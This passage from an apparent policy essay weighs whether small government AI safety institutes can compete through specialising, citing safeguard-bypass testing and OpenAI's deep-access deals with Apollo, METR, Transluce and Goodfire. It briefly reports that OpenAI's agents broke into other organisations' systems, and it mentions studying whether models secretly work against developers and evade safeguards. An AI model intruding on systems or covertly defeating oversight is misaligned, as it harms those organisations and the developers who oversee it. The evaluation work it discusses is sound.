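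However, finding an important flaw doesn't always require a large organisation. Experts defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards with six hours of work, and a team at the US centre, which has a budget of about $10 million, got a major product fixed in a day. Both teams had experience and access that a new institute would lack, so one staffed by a few recent graduates should not expect the same results.

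The claim about minimum size is therefore too broad. It seems right for hard cyber and biological tests, but it is wrong for interpreting foreign results, testing a chatbot in the national language or helping to write a standard. Even for the hard tests, nobody has shown what the minimum size is. Finding out would require institutes of several sizes to attempt the same tests, and most small institutes have sensibly not attempted them.

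### Can a niche make up for size?

Singapore's record suggests that specialising can make up for a small budget when an institute wants other testers to adopt its method. Specialising may also help an institute win deep access to developers' models, but this is less certain, and the best evidence comes from outside government. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give four specialist evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, deep access to its internal models and systems, which can include source code and training data, depending on the work.

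None of the four has a government's powers, but each offers a particular skill. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI is still training them. A small public institute with equally rare skills might get similar access.

Political pressure complicates this example too. OpenAI announced the agreements after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and said the agreements supported its commitments under an accord with the White House. It also chose the evaluators. A government institute may be less welcome than a private specialist because it can pass what it learns to ministers who might want to regulate the company.

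The agreements also mean more competition for any small institute that hopes to specialise in the same subjects. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think competition from other public bodies and American non-profits threatens even the UK institute's relevance, and they advise it to concentrate on work where it adds something unique. A smaller institute has even more reason to do so, and its best niche is probably one where its government already has an advantage, such as the national language, the health service or a local payment system.

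Work in a niche like this will not necessarily lead a developer to change a frontier model. There is no public evidence, for example, that the Network's multilingual exercise did. Good proof would be a system card in which a developer credits a small institute with finding a failure in Korean or Swahili and describes the fix. An institute could try to get such proof without early access by documenting a failure in a public model, asking the developer for a written reply and running the same test on the next version.
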